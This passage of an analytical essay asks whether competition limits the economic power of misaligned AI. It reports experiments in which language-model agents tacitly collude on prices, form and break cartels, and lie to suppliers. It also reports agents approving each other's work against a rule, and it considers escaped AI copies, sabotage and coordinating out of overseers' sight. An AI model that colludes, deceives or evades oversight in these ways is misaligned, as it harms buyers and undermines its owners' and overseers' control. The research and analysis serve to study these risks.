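Korinek and Vipra doubt that user data are the main source of improvement in general-purpose models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can benefit more from data than leaders if each additional piece adds much less than the last. Data may matter more in specialized work. A firm whose AI has handled a million insurance claims has data on rare kinds of fraud that a newcomer using the same model lacks.

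### Customers who cannot easily leave

Suppose a client would lose $600 in time and errors by switching to another AI bookkeeping service. Its current provider can then overcharge it by a total of almost $600 before leaving is worthwhile. Providers anticipate this, so they will compete for new clients with discounts of up to $600, and the winner may earn no economic profit over the whole relationship. Switching costs are most profitable for firms that signed up their customers before serious rivals appeared. A market stays concentrated if one firm already has most of the customers and few new customers arrive. That firm has much less protection if customers can take their records with them or already use two suppliers.

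Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, show how a developer might create switching costs. They consider a firm that builds an application on one developer's model and gradually learns how to adapt it. Later a second developer offers a rival model. When the firm learns little that is specific to the first model, the first developer charges a high fee and lets the firm leave. When the firm learns more, the first developer keeps the fee high and discloses less about its model, because that information would also help the firm adapt the rival's. When the firm learns a great deal, the first developer cuts its fee so that the firm uses the model heavily and becomes too experienced with it to switch.

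Switching costs make price cuts harder to interpret. Anthropic's discounts in the third quarter of 2026 may have reflected strong competition, or they may have been an investment in customers who will pay more later. Xu and colleagues find that a developer has more trouble keeping customers whose experience carries over to other models.

### When AI suppliers have market power

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) examines a country that buys its AI from a foreign monopolist. The monopolist can charge each firm that uses its AI an access fee, plus a usage fee for each unit. Usage fees raise firms' costs and therefore their prices, while access fees reduce the number of firms and the variety of products.

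Their model has free entry, so each firm's margin just covers its fixed costs. Suppose customers spend $100 million a year on bookkeeping, firms keep a fifth of that after running costs, and each firm pays $100,000 for a licence. A firm then needs $500,000 in sales to break even, so the market supports 200 firms. If the AI supplier adds an access fee of $300,000 per firm, each firm needs $2 million in sales and only 50 survive. Those 50 earn no economic profit, like the original 200, while the supplier collects $15 million in access fees.

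The monopolist's usage fee has an upper limit, because firms will hire people again if AI gets too expensive. Athey and Scott Morton find that the monopolist typically sets its fees at that limit. Workers who lose their jobs to AI accept lower pay elsewhere, which makes them cheaper to hire back and lowers the limit. These workers can still lose twice, first when cheap AI replaces them and again when the supplier raises its price. Capping only one of the fees lets the monopolist raise the other, so a regulator would have to control both.

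Falling computing costs may reduce the profits of firms that build on another company's AI model, even as the supplier earns more and consumers benefit. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) finds this in an economic model of one supplier and two competing firms that adapt the supplier's AI model with their own data.

### A way out of the commodity trap

In their 2026 essay *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur predict that AI developers will struggle to profit from selling access to models but may do very well selling products that customers can't easily replace.

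Narayanan and Kapur believe that access to models meets the conditions for Bertrand's price war unusually well. At least three companies offer models of similar quality. Customers can see this from hundreds of public tests, and they can switch with little effort. Developers have similar costs because ideas spread fast, and none has a local monopoly like those that protected some railways. They can change prices freely, and competition from slightly weaker models makes collusion unlikely.

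They expect these conditions to matter most once larger training runs stop producing much better models and the computing shortage ends. The 2026 accounts can't refute a prediction about that later period, but OpenRouter buyers have already passed up far cheaper models, which is some evidence against the last condition.

The essay compares AI with six industries that needed enormous investment: railways, electricity, telecommunications, aviation, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. American railways returned an estimated 15 percent a year up to 1860, but many went bankrupt once capacity caught up with demand. In the late 1990s, telecommunications firms increased their capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and investors lost about $2 trillion. Airlines typically keep 2 to 4 percent of revenue as profit, which often doesn't cover the cost of their capital. In these three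 industries and in electricity, most of the value went to customers and to businesses that used the infrastructure.

Cloud computing and chip manufacturing did better. Cloud companies made leaving expensive through long contracts, charges for moving data out and services that worked only on their own systems. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC gained a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips.

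High sales volumes would not make up for thin margins. Narayanan and Kapur start from estimates that companies will have invested $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that within five years at a net margin of 5 percent, the companies would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output.

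Developers therefore have to find another source of profit, and Narayanan and Kapur think it very unlikely that one of them will get far ahead of all the others. They expect developers to copy business software companies, which have had gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades. An AI product that a company uses every day accumulates the company's documents, habits and working methods, which a rival's product would lack at first. Long contracts also make leaving harder. Employees may forget how to work without the product or become attached to its personality, as happened with GPT-4o, which OpenAI brought back in response to users' protests. Customers also find it hard to judge the quality of work such as writing or legal advice, even after receiving it, so they may stay with a name they trust.

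The strongest lock-in would come from "digital workers", AI agents that companies use like employees. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first from a leading developer. An agent that works with every team learns many things that nobody has written down. Unless the customer can transfer that knowledge to another system, it effectively cannot replace the agent. Digital workers would also let developers compete for what companies spend on labour, which is far more than they spend on software.

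Customers can anticipate lock-in, and Narayanan and Kapur expect digital workers to meet more resistance than any other AI product. Experienced buyers will insist on the right to move their data, and open standards could make it easy to switch between agents. Microsoft and Google already sell software to most large companies and can include AI at no visible extra cost. Some attempts at lock-in have already failed. OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT, never attracted enough activity to keep customers from leaving.

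Mihir Kshirsagar, Narayanan's colleague at Princeton, disputes the lesson from history. He argues that railways, electricity companies and telecommunications firms failed to keep more of the value they created mainly because governments regulated them. If so, AI developers could earn much more than those firms did, unless governments regulate them too. Narayanan and Kapur reply that the theory of price competition predicts thin margins even without regulation.

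The six industries don't show which explanation is right. Governments never set prices for cloud computing or advanced chips, the two profitable industries, so both fit Kshirsagar's explanation as well as Narayanan and Kapur's. Aviation and fibre-optic cable support Narayanan and Kapur, because American airlines kept losing investors' money long after the government stopped setting fares in 1978, and the fibre crash came from too much capacity. But electricity supports Kshirsagar, because electricity companies usually had local monopolies and could have charged far more if regulators had let them.

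### Dominant firms that use the same AI as everyone else

A misaligned AI could also profit from a dominant business that merely uses AI. Between 1982 and 2012 any American firm could buy computers, yet sales became more concentrated. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor et al., 2020) uses census data on six broad sectors covering most of the private economy. In all six, the four largest firms in the average industry increased their share of sales. In retail the share roughly doubled to about 30 percent, and in manufacturing it rose from about 38 to 43 percent.

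Workers' share of income tended to fall most in the industries that became more concentrated, mainly because sales moved to firms that already paid out little of their income in wages. The share at the typical firm changed much less. Concentration also rose more in industries with faster technical progress. Autor and colleagues interpret this as the rise of "superstar" firms, highly productive companies that can win large parts of the market with even small advantages.

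Such figures don't prove that the winners could charge high prices. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that national figures may not match any market in which firms actually compete, and that efficient firms can win customers without weakening competition. But a superstar firm can still make large profits without charging high prices, because its costs are lower than its rivals'.

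AI could take this much further. A handful of developers might sell superhuman models so cheaply that everyone can afford one, while one to three firms still dominate each sector in every large region. A company that runs most of a continent's transport might employ a few thousand technicians instead of millions of drivers. Anyone could start a competing firm with the same AI, just as anyone can open an online shop today, but most customers would still buy from the dominant firms.

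To dominate, large firms would need an advantage that small ones can't rent along with the model. One possibility is easier management. Many firms become less efficient as they grow because thousands of employees are hard to coordinate, and a firm staffed by copies of one AI might avoid that. But the OECD finds that AI helps small teams do work that used to need a large staff, which would lead to more firms.

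Two bookkeeping firms may use the same model, but only one may have ten years of clients' records, a name that banks trust and a licence to audit accounts. Firms also need a way to reach users. Athey and Scott Morton point out that the few companies that control phone operating systems, office software and online platforms can make this hard for a new AI application, even if it is better.

Firms may not have equal access to the models themselves either. According to Narayanan and Kapur, Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, predicts that leading developers will let their sales of model access decline to protect more profitable products. A small bookkeeping firm would then have to use an older or open-weight model, while the developer's own digital workers used the best one.

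### What a misaligned AI would have to control

Most of these forces would work against a misaligned AI that founded its own company. In the marketplace example, a third marketplace that opened when A had 1,000 customers would have to be about $100 a month better or cheaper to win over a customer who was otherwise indifferent. An AI with little money could not afford that. Its best chance would be in a new market that had not yet tipped, but even there it would need luck or investors willing to cover early losses.

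For an AI system, taking charge of a firm that already dominates its market would be quicker than building one. Skyfall has shown that owners will let an AI system run businesses they have bought. The profits would still belong to the owners, and an AI that moved them to its own account would be stealing. But the AI could legally choose suppliers, sign contracts and decide what the firm builds. A manager has more freedom in these decisions at a firm with high margins than at one that barely covers its costs, because wasteful spending doesn't soon drive the high-margin firm out of business.

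The dominant firm could also depend on a misaligned AI. The AI could then have influence through the assets and customers that its developer and the firm already had, without acquiring any of its own. A digital worker with knowledge of how every team operates would be expensive to remove, even if managers had begun to distrust it. If one developer's model ran the leading firms in several industries, the same misaligned system could influence all of those industries at once.

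Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns of a similar dependence on the companies that make AI, which could cut off a whole country's access to essential applications. He compares this to a national strike, and adds that the danger depends on how easily and cheaply others can catch up with the leading models. For a firm that uses AI, the danger also depends on whether a substitute is ready. A firm that keeps its records in a form any model can read, and regularly gives part of its work to a second supplier, can switch away from a model at much lower cost. Buyers usually take these precautions to get better prices, but the precautions would also make a misaligned model easier to replace.

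## Whether competing AI agents undercut each other or collude

Prices can stay high even without a dominant firm if sellers stop competing. Premise 3 rules this out by assuming that sellers act independently and undercut one another. AI could undermine that assumption if agents working for rival firms learn to keep prices up together, or if many firms leave their pricing to copies of the same model.

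### Sellers and decision-makers

Suppose 1,000 bookkeeping firms of equal size let AI agents set their prices, and the agents run on five models, each used by 200 firms. The market scores 10 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, close to perfect competition, if each firm counts as a separate competitor, but 2,000 if all the firms using the same model count as one. In the Cournot example, 1,000 independent sellers together earn 0.4 percent of a monopolist's profit, while five together earn 56 percent.

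Copies of one model that work for different firms are still rivals if each tries to raise its own firm's profit, and they have different instructions, records and customers. But they probably react similarly to the same news, so each can make a good guess at what the others will charge.

Firms with different owners can also get their prices from a common source. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025), the department targeted information sharing as a way to coordinate.

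### When a cartel holds

A cartel is a group of sellers that agree to keep prices high. Tacit collusion has the same effect without an agreement, because each seller expects its rivals to punish a price cut. The difference matters for an AI that wants to earn money lawfully. Price-fixing agreements are a crime in the United States and illegal in most other countries, but a firm may generally keep its price high because it expects others to do the same.

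Suppose *n* identical sellers all charge the monopoly price, so each earns 1/*n* of the monopoly profit in every period. A seller that shaves its price takes almost the whole profit for one period. The others then sell at cost for ever, and it earns nothing more. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period. Keeping the price up is worth 1/*n* + δ/*n* + δ²/*n* and so on, which adds up to 1/[*n*(1 − δ)] monopoly profits, while cheating is worth one. The cartel can therefore hold if

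δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two sellers must value next period's profit at no less than 0.5 of today's, ten sellers at 0.9 and a thousand at 0.999.

A period is the time rivals take to notice a price cut and respond. If that takes a year and the interest rate is 10 percent a year, δ is about 0.91, and a cartel of up to 11 sellers can hold. If sellers check each other's prices every day, δ is 0.9997, and the limit rises to more than 3,800. AI agents that watch prices constantly leave a seller who cheats very little time to profit, so on this condition alone, even a thousand bookkeepers could collude.

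Collusion is harder when sellers may soon go out of business, because they care less about future profit. With yearly periods and a 20 percent chance of closing before the next one, δ drops from 0.91 to 0.73, which can sustain collusion among at most three sellers. Secret discounts also make collusion harder by delaying punishment. Punishing a seller by selling at cost forever hurts the punishers too, so they may not carry it out. The condition also assumes that the sellers have settled on a price and that no new ones will enter.

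### Groups that cover only part of the market

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses from Horizontal Merger*, found that sellers who merge can earn less profit than they did as rivals. In the Cournot example with ten sellers, each earns $132,000 a year. The table compares what a group of them earns separately with what it earns acting as one. The same figures apply to copies of one model that coordinate how much their firms sell.

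| Sellers in the group | Group's profit as rivals | Group's profit acting as one | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $264,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| 5 | $661,000 | $327,000 | $327,000 |
| 8 | $1.06 million | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| 9 | $1.19 million | $1.78 million | $1.78 million |
| 10 | $1.32 million | $4.00 million | none left |

The group sells less in order to raise the price, and the outsiders respond by selling more. Only a group of nine or ten gains. With nine in the group, the one outsider earns about nine times as much as each member. A member that left would raise its profit from $198,000 to $1 million, so a voluntary group of nine would probably break up.

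Deneckere and Davidson showed in *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition* (1985) that smaller groups can gain by coordinating prices when products differ and sellers compete on price. When the group raises its prices, outsiders profit by raising theirs too. But the group's gain can be tiny. Suppose ten sellers have no running costs, and each sells 10 − 2*p* units plus the average of the other nine prices, where *p* is its own price. Without coordination, each charges $3.33. If two coordinate, their profit rises by 0.2 percent. A group of five would gain 2.3 percent and a group of nine almost 10 percent, and the outsiders would gain more than the members in every case.

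In Bertrand's model, where products are identical and sellers have unlimited capacity, a group of sellers gains nothing from coordinating if even one equally efficient outsider keeps undercutting it. An AI model that runs a fifth of the firms in a market is therefore unlikely to raise profits much by coordinating its own copies unless the other AI models cooperate.

### Language models that set prices

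In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether language models would keep prices up without being told to. Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the experiment and repeats part of it with another model.

In the original experiment, two agents running on GPT-4 sold slightly different products that cost $1 to make. The agents set prices in each of 300 rounds and could not communicate with each other. Before setting its price, each agent saw both agents' prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, as well as notes it had written to itself. The competitive price in this market, at which neither seller would gain by changing only its own price, is $1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge $1.93 and earn about 50% more profit on each product than at the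 competitive price.

The instructions were to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion. One version included a warning against anything that would undermine profitability, while the other included encouragement to explore and a note that pricing below the competitor can increase sales. Over 21 runs of each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level, and the first led to total profits close to a monopolist's.

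The agents often mentioned the danger of a price war in their notes. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged significantly more. Agents also tended to raise their prices after a rival's increase and lower them after a rival's cut, as they would if they were rewarding and punishing each other.

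Garra's agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 and colluded less. With the first version of the instructions, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the second version, the average price was below the competitive level. Two sentences in the prompt and the choice of model thus both had a large effect on what sellers earned.

Those products differed, so sellers could make some profit even without colluding. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, also studied the harsher case in which products are identical and every buyer goes to the cheaper seller. Conventional learning programs usually end up pricing near cost in that case, but many take between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to get there. At one price a minute, 10 million rounds would take 19 years. Language models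 adapt much faster, and they profited from undercutting the conventional programs.

Whether language models kept prices high when competing with each other depended on how the researchers had set them up. Agents that saw the full record of rivals' prices and named one price per round kept prices high, even with identical products. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, every 25 or 50 rounds. When these agents faced others of the same kind, their prices drifted towards the competitive level.

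When Bichler and colleagues mixed two kinds of agent, one sometimes held its price near the maximum while the other learned how far to undercut it. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win some customers, then raised it again. Both could keep their prices above cost without an agreement or even a stable price. Buyers pay more as a result, although Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for legal reasons.

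In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), language models act as sellers that choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. They produced less than the competitive amount, both in pairs and in larger markets. The highest prices were either two or three times the competitive level, since the paper describes them both as 200 percent of that level and as 200 percent above it. Poor arithmetic does not easily explain why the models came closer to the best choice on investment, which affects only their own costs, than on output, which affects everyone's price.

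In the larger markets, medium and large firms held back production, while some small firms produced more than the competitive amount, like the outsiders in the merger example. Prices returned to the competitive level when Deshpande and Jacobson made the few largest firms choose the most profitable output given the previous round.

However, high prices aren't always a sign of collusion. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated a 1962 experiment in which buyers and sellers post offers and accept each other's. They used 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all running on the same model, and set the buyers' limits and sellers' costs so that the competitive price was $2.00. By the fifth round, human traders in the original experiment averaged $2.03. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged $2.24 and GPT-5.4 mini $2.13, but GPT-5.4 averaged $1.82, which favoured buyers.

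The GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers by a cent and made only two to four of the six worthwhile trades, so they missed much of the available profit. A cartel would have increased the sellers' share of that profit. Struski and colleagues conclude that researchers can't safely treat high prices or small price cuts as proof of collusion. Their objection is weaker against Keppo and colleagues, who first checked that their agents could find both the monopoly and competitive prices to within 5 percent.

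### Different agents and more sellers

Most of these experiments paired agents that had the same model and instructions. Keppo and colleagues varied both, using agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed patient agents to maximise profit over a long horizon, while short-sighted agents considered only immediate profit. Some agents competed with Q-learning, a simple program that learns prices by trial and error.

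| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data, one with less | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and Q-learning | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

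Using models of different sizes had little effect on collusion. The 32-billion-parameter model tended to set the price, and the 14-billion-parameter model followed. Differences in goals and information weakened collusion much more. A short-sighted seller has little to fear from future punishment, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices doesn't know when to punish. Both results are consistent with the cartel condition.

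The number of sellers also made a large difference, but adding sellers did not always lower prices. Three agents took longer than two to settle on a price but ended further above the competitive level. Five agents never settled into collusion during the experiment. The condition requires a δ of only 0.8 for five sellers, which patient agents should easily meet, so they probably had trouble finding a common price rather than resisting the temptation to cheat.

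If language-model agents struggle to collude in a group of only five sellers, tacit collusion among thousands of bookkeepers looks unlikely, at least while each works out its price alone.

Keppo and colleagues also cite evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, where Assad and colleagues (2024) found that pricing software raised margins only when all local competitors had adopted it. That software was not a language model, but the finding suggests that one station using a different method can be enough to keep prices down.

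### Replacing a partner or removing the reward

AI models are replaced often, which should make it harder for them to keep colluding with rivals. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what happens when one of two colluding agents loses its memory. The agents reviewed each other's code rather than selling anything, and a rule allowed them to approve code only after reading a complete log of the other's work. The logs were too long to send, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything. But approving usually earned more points, and Cahyono counted it as collusion when both agents approved.

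Pairs of agents often kept colluding after being notified that they would no longer earn points for it. They went on approving each other's work in 56 percent of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97 percent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100 percent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A warning that named the violation and took away points cut the rate to 19 percent for GPT-6-Luna, but the rate stayed above 80 percent for the other two models.

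Replacing one of the colluding agents with a new one ended the collusion only if the reward had also stopped. The new agent then rejected everything, although the old agent still approved most of the work it saw. While the reward continued, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one new agent colluded within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs that paired an old colluder with a new agent running a different model.

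Wiping both memories ended the collusion every time, but deleting only part of them usually didn't. If a bookkeeping firm upgrades its model but keeps the old one's notes and emails, the new model might therefore continue the old one's collusion on prices.

Pricing may work differently. These agents were breaking a rule they could not satisfy, and they stopped almost completely once Cahyono allowed complete logs. A seller can always act lawfully by charging less. Cahyono also tried a pricing experiment, but even fresh agents did not start from competitive prices, so it couldn't show whether collusion had persisted.

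### Price floors in Vending-Bench Arena

In the pricing experiments, agents could communicate only through their prices. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena also lets them send emails, trade and transfer money. It is the competitive version of a simulated business described in the company's *Vending-Bench 2*. Each agent starts with $500 and a vending machine, buys stock from suppliers, sets prices and tries to end a simulated year with as much money as possible. In the arena, the machines stand at the same location, and each agent gets its own score.

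Agents agreed on prices in many of the 2026 games. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded three other models to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found in May that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes five arena games from June in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. In one game, Fable 5 wrote, "It's technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant".

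The best-documented breach of a price agreement came in July, in a game between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to the TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within days, and cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it because it judged that Sol had competed rather than cheated. When Opus also cut its price to $2.14, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus, but the management never intervened.

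The breach did little harm to profits at first, as both sellers' margins fell only from the agreed 65 cents a bottle to 64. If Sol expected Opus only to match its price, cheating cost it a cent per bottle and brought in a day of extra sales. The cartel condition assumes a much harsher punishment, in which every seller sells at cost forever.

Opus broke eleven agreements that July, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Sol finished first in the arena with about $7,400, followed by Opus with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Vending Times reports that Opus finished first with $11,182, but that was its average when it ran a machine alone.

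Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion by any of the three models in a later set of four games. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, but Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it each time. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers about the prices it had paid elsewhere.

| Model | Final balance alone | Final balance in the arena | Difference |
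|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

The three models that didn't collude ended with an average balance of $8,851, compared with about $5,870 for the three that did. The September models may have been better at running a business, but the balances provide no evidence that collusion raised profits.

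Profits also fell much less than the theory predicts. With three sellers, each would earn a quarter of the monopoly profit in Cournot's model and nothing in Bertrand's, but the September models kept 73 to 88 percent of what they had made alone. The arena may have more customers because it places the machines on a busy tourist street, and agents can avoid direct competition by stocking different products.

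### From simulated markets to open ones

In most of these simulations, two to five sellers compete and no others can enter. In an open market, if all ten sellers in the Cournot example charged the monopoly price, each would earn $400,000 a year instead of $132,000, which would give an eleventh firm even more reason to enter. The cartel would have to persuade each newcomer to join and give it a share of the profit, or lose customers to it. Adding a third seller to Garra's two-agent market lowered prices more than a warning in the prompt or a simulated system of damages did.

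Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* was a trial of fifteen real businesses in an open market. The businesses had little room to collude because they sold unrelated things, such as funeral programmes and translations, and so had no common price to fix.

Unlike the simulated buyers, large customers of AI companies also negotiate private discounts. A seller that can't see its rivals' discounts is like the agent with less data, whose market ended only 7 percent above the competitive price. But AI developers publish their list prices and are few enough to follow each other closely. Where customers respond as weakly to price as they do on OpenRouter, sellers could keep prices up for a long time without colluding.

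The agents' willingness to collude changes with each release, so experiments on GPT-4 or DeepSeek-R1 may be a poor guide to current models. Developers may have trained newer models to refuse. A misaligned AI might still be willing to collude, but a price agreement would achieve little if most competitors refused to join. Training models to refuse is less effective against tacit collusion, because a model can follow a rival's price without considering whether it is colluding.

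Each seller also gains less from collusion as the number of sellers grows. If a thousand sellers in the Cournot example managed to charge the monopoly price, each would earn $4,000 of the $4 million profit. Premise 5, that no one system collects a large surplus, can therefore hold even if premise 3 fails. The exception is a market where one decision-maker controls many of the sellers and can use their combined earnings.

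### Copies that share a goal

Copies of a misaligned AI that share its goals have no reason to undercut one another, so the cartel condition would not apply to them. They could keep colluding even as nine of the ten sellers in a Cournot market, where an ordinary cartel member would earn five times as much by leaving.

Competition from outsiders would still limit them. If the copies ran 200 of the 1,000 bookkeeping firms, they would lose money by holding back sales, just as the smaller groups do in the merger example. They would often do best to compete like everyone else and pool their earnings. But those earnings would belong to the owners of 200 separate firms. If a copy helped the group by charging more or less than was best for its own firm, that firm would earn less, and its owner might replace the copy.

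None of the experiments tested for this kind of coordination. The agents had instructions to make money for themselves, so even two copies of one model were colluding for profit. Being copies also made little difference in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, where two identical models raised prices by 22 percent and two of different sizes raised them by 21 percent. In Vending-Bench Arena, agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones, so they could not have favoured their own copies.

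A little evidence suggests that copies could easily coordinate if they shared a goal. Cahyono cites research in which models from the same family were more likely to make the same choice when they couldn't communicate. That could help copies settle on a plan without leaving messages for overseers to find. The research doesn't show that copies have goals beyond what their separate users ask for.

Andon Labs could test for such a goal by telling agents which rivals are copies of themselves and recording whether they give those copies money or cheap stock at their own expense. An agent whose only goal was a high balance would not do this unless it expected something in return.

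## What thin margins do and do not prevent

An AI system can be powerful even if competition keeps its profits small. A business with a thin margin may still handle enormous sums, and money is only one source of power. So even if no single system collects a large surplus (premise 5), the claim that such a system cannot buy decisive power (premise 6) needs its own defence.

### Profit, revenue and two kinds of assets

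Suppose an AI system runs a company with sales of $2 trillion a year and a margin of 1 percent, or $20 billion in profit. The other $1.98 trillion pays for goods, wages, computing and rent. An AI that decides who gets that money has influence over suppliers and employees even if it keeps none of it.

Competition limits this influence too. If the AI overpaid by about 1 percent on everything, the profit would disappear and the owners would want to know why. But giving away 0.1 percent of the spending to favoured suppliers would cost only about $2 billion and lower the margin from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. Interchangeable suppliers usually charge the same price, so choosing a favourite among them would usually cost nothing.

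Price competition can reduce an AI's profit while increasing its influence over assets it manages but doesn't own. A fund manager that charges 0.05 percent a year on $2 trillion of clients' savings collects $1 billion in annual fees, yet it may be able to vote $2 trillion of shares. In a comment on Xu and Shulman, a reader named Hoagy points out that managed money can grow much faster than anyone's own capital, and gives the investment firm BlackRock as an example. As Hoagy understands it, the large index funds gathered trillions of dollars by charging slightly less, without having a better strategy.

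| Quantity | Example | Who can use it | Effect of strong competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $20 billion a year | The owners, as they like | Falls towards a normal return |
| Revenue | $2 trillion a year | Whoever approves spending, for the company's purposes | Leaves little room for waste, but sales can stay large |
| Assets owned | $500 billion | The owner, as it likes | Grow at the normal return |
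| Assets managed for others | $2 trillion | The manager, within clients' instructions | Can grow quickly if fees are low |

An AI could lose control of revenue and managed assets overnight if the owners dismissed it or the clients withdrew their money. A misaligned AI that expected people to turn against it would therefore have good reason to want assets of its own.

### Who owns an AI's earnings

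The profit of a lawful business belongs to its human owners, even if an AI runs the business. The AI could build up its own wealth only if the law let it own property or if it stole from the owners, which auditors can detect.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property rights would change this. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities for AI agents, called "A-corps", which would also change it. The paper considers the objection that successful A-corps would accumulate resources and hasten humanity's loss of power. It replies that the returns from automating labour will go somewhere with or without A-corps, and that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

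The point about voting is fair as long as elections decide what governments do. But who receives the returns also matters a great deal. A misaligned AI that receives them itself can keep reinvesting them for as long as it likes without asking anyone, whereas if they go to human shareholders, it has to persuade those shareholders again each time it wants to spend.

### One AI against its own developer

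An AI that escapes and goes into business alone has a further handicap, because its developer has the same model and far more computing power. In Xu and Shulman's example, the developer, Alpha, has its own copies of the escaped AI, Alice, and they can do any work that Alice can do. If Alpha has 10,000 times as much computing power as the escaped copy and uses 90 percent of it to check its own copies, it still has 1,000 times as much as the escaped copy for useful work.

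Xu and Shulman compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. They estimate that the employee would catch up in 13 years by growing at twice the fund's rate. The 13-year figure is correct only if the employee's wealth doubles every year relative to the fund's. Hoagy calculates 189 years for an employee who earns 10 percent a year while the fund earns 5 percent. Compounding both returns exactly gives 198 years.

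Other readers rejected the whole comparison. Donald Hobson doubted that anyone can measure an agent's "resources" this way. He argued that money that belongs to one party on paper can end up benefiting another, a weak opponent can sabotage a rich company, and a decisive invention might require only insight and ordinary laboratory equipment.

Daniel Kokotajlo agreed, and cited Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who came from one small region in a single generation and conquered far larger populations. He added that the copies of Alice inside Alpha might refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company's plans. Alpha's extra computing power could then give it little advantage. Alpha would also have to obey the law, although it might be able to call on the government for military strikes.

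These replies are good reasons to doubt that an AI with little money must have little power. But most of them involve sabotage, theft or deception, so they don't show that an AI would gain power from lawful earnings. Kokotajlo's uncooperative copies are the hardest case for overseers, because deliberately bad work can look like an honest failure.

### How long a patient owner needs

An AI that owns assets can grow wealthier relative to other owners without earning any economic profit, by spending a smaller share of its normal return than they do.

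Let *s* be its share of the world's wealth at the start and *g* the difference between its continuous growth rate and everyone else's. The ratio of other people's wealth to its own is (1 − *s*)/*s*, and this ratio shrinks at the rate *g*. The AI owns half of everything when the ratio reaches one, which takes

ln[(1 − *s*)/*s*]/*g* years

An AI that starts with 0.1 percent needs ln(999)/*g*, or about 6.9/*g*. The table also shows smaller starting fortunes, assuming world wealth of $500 trillion.

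| Starting wealth | 3 points faster | 10 points faster | 300 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion (0.1%) | 230 years | 69 years | 2.3 years |
| $20 billion | 338 years | 101 years | 3.4 years |
| $1 million | 668 years | 200 years | 6.7 years |

A fortune 500,000 times smaller takes only about three times as long, so the growth advantage matters much more than the starting amount.

Thin margins limit that advantage. If the normal return is 5 percent and other owners spend three fifths of it, the wealth of an AI that spends nothing grows 3 percentage points faster than theirs. If they spent all of it, the AI's wealth would grow 5 points faster, and it would need 138 years. To grow its wealth 10 points faster, the AI would have to earn more than the normal return, which competition is supposed to prevent. The time needed is much shorter if technology raises the return on all capital,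 as it does in Trammell and Korinek's models.

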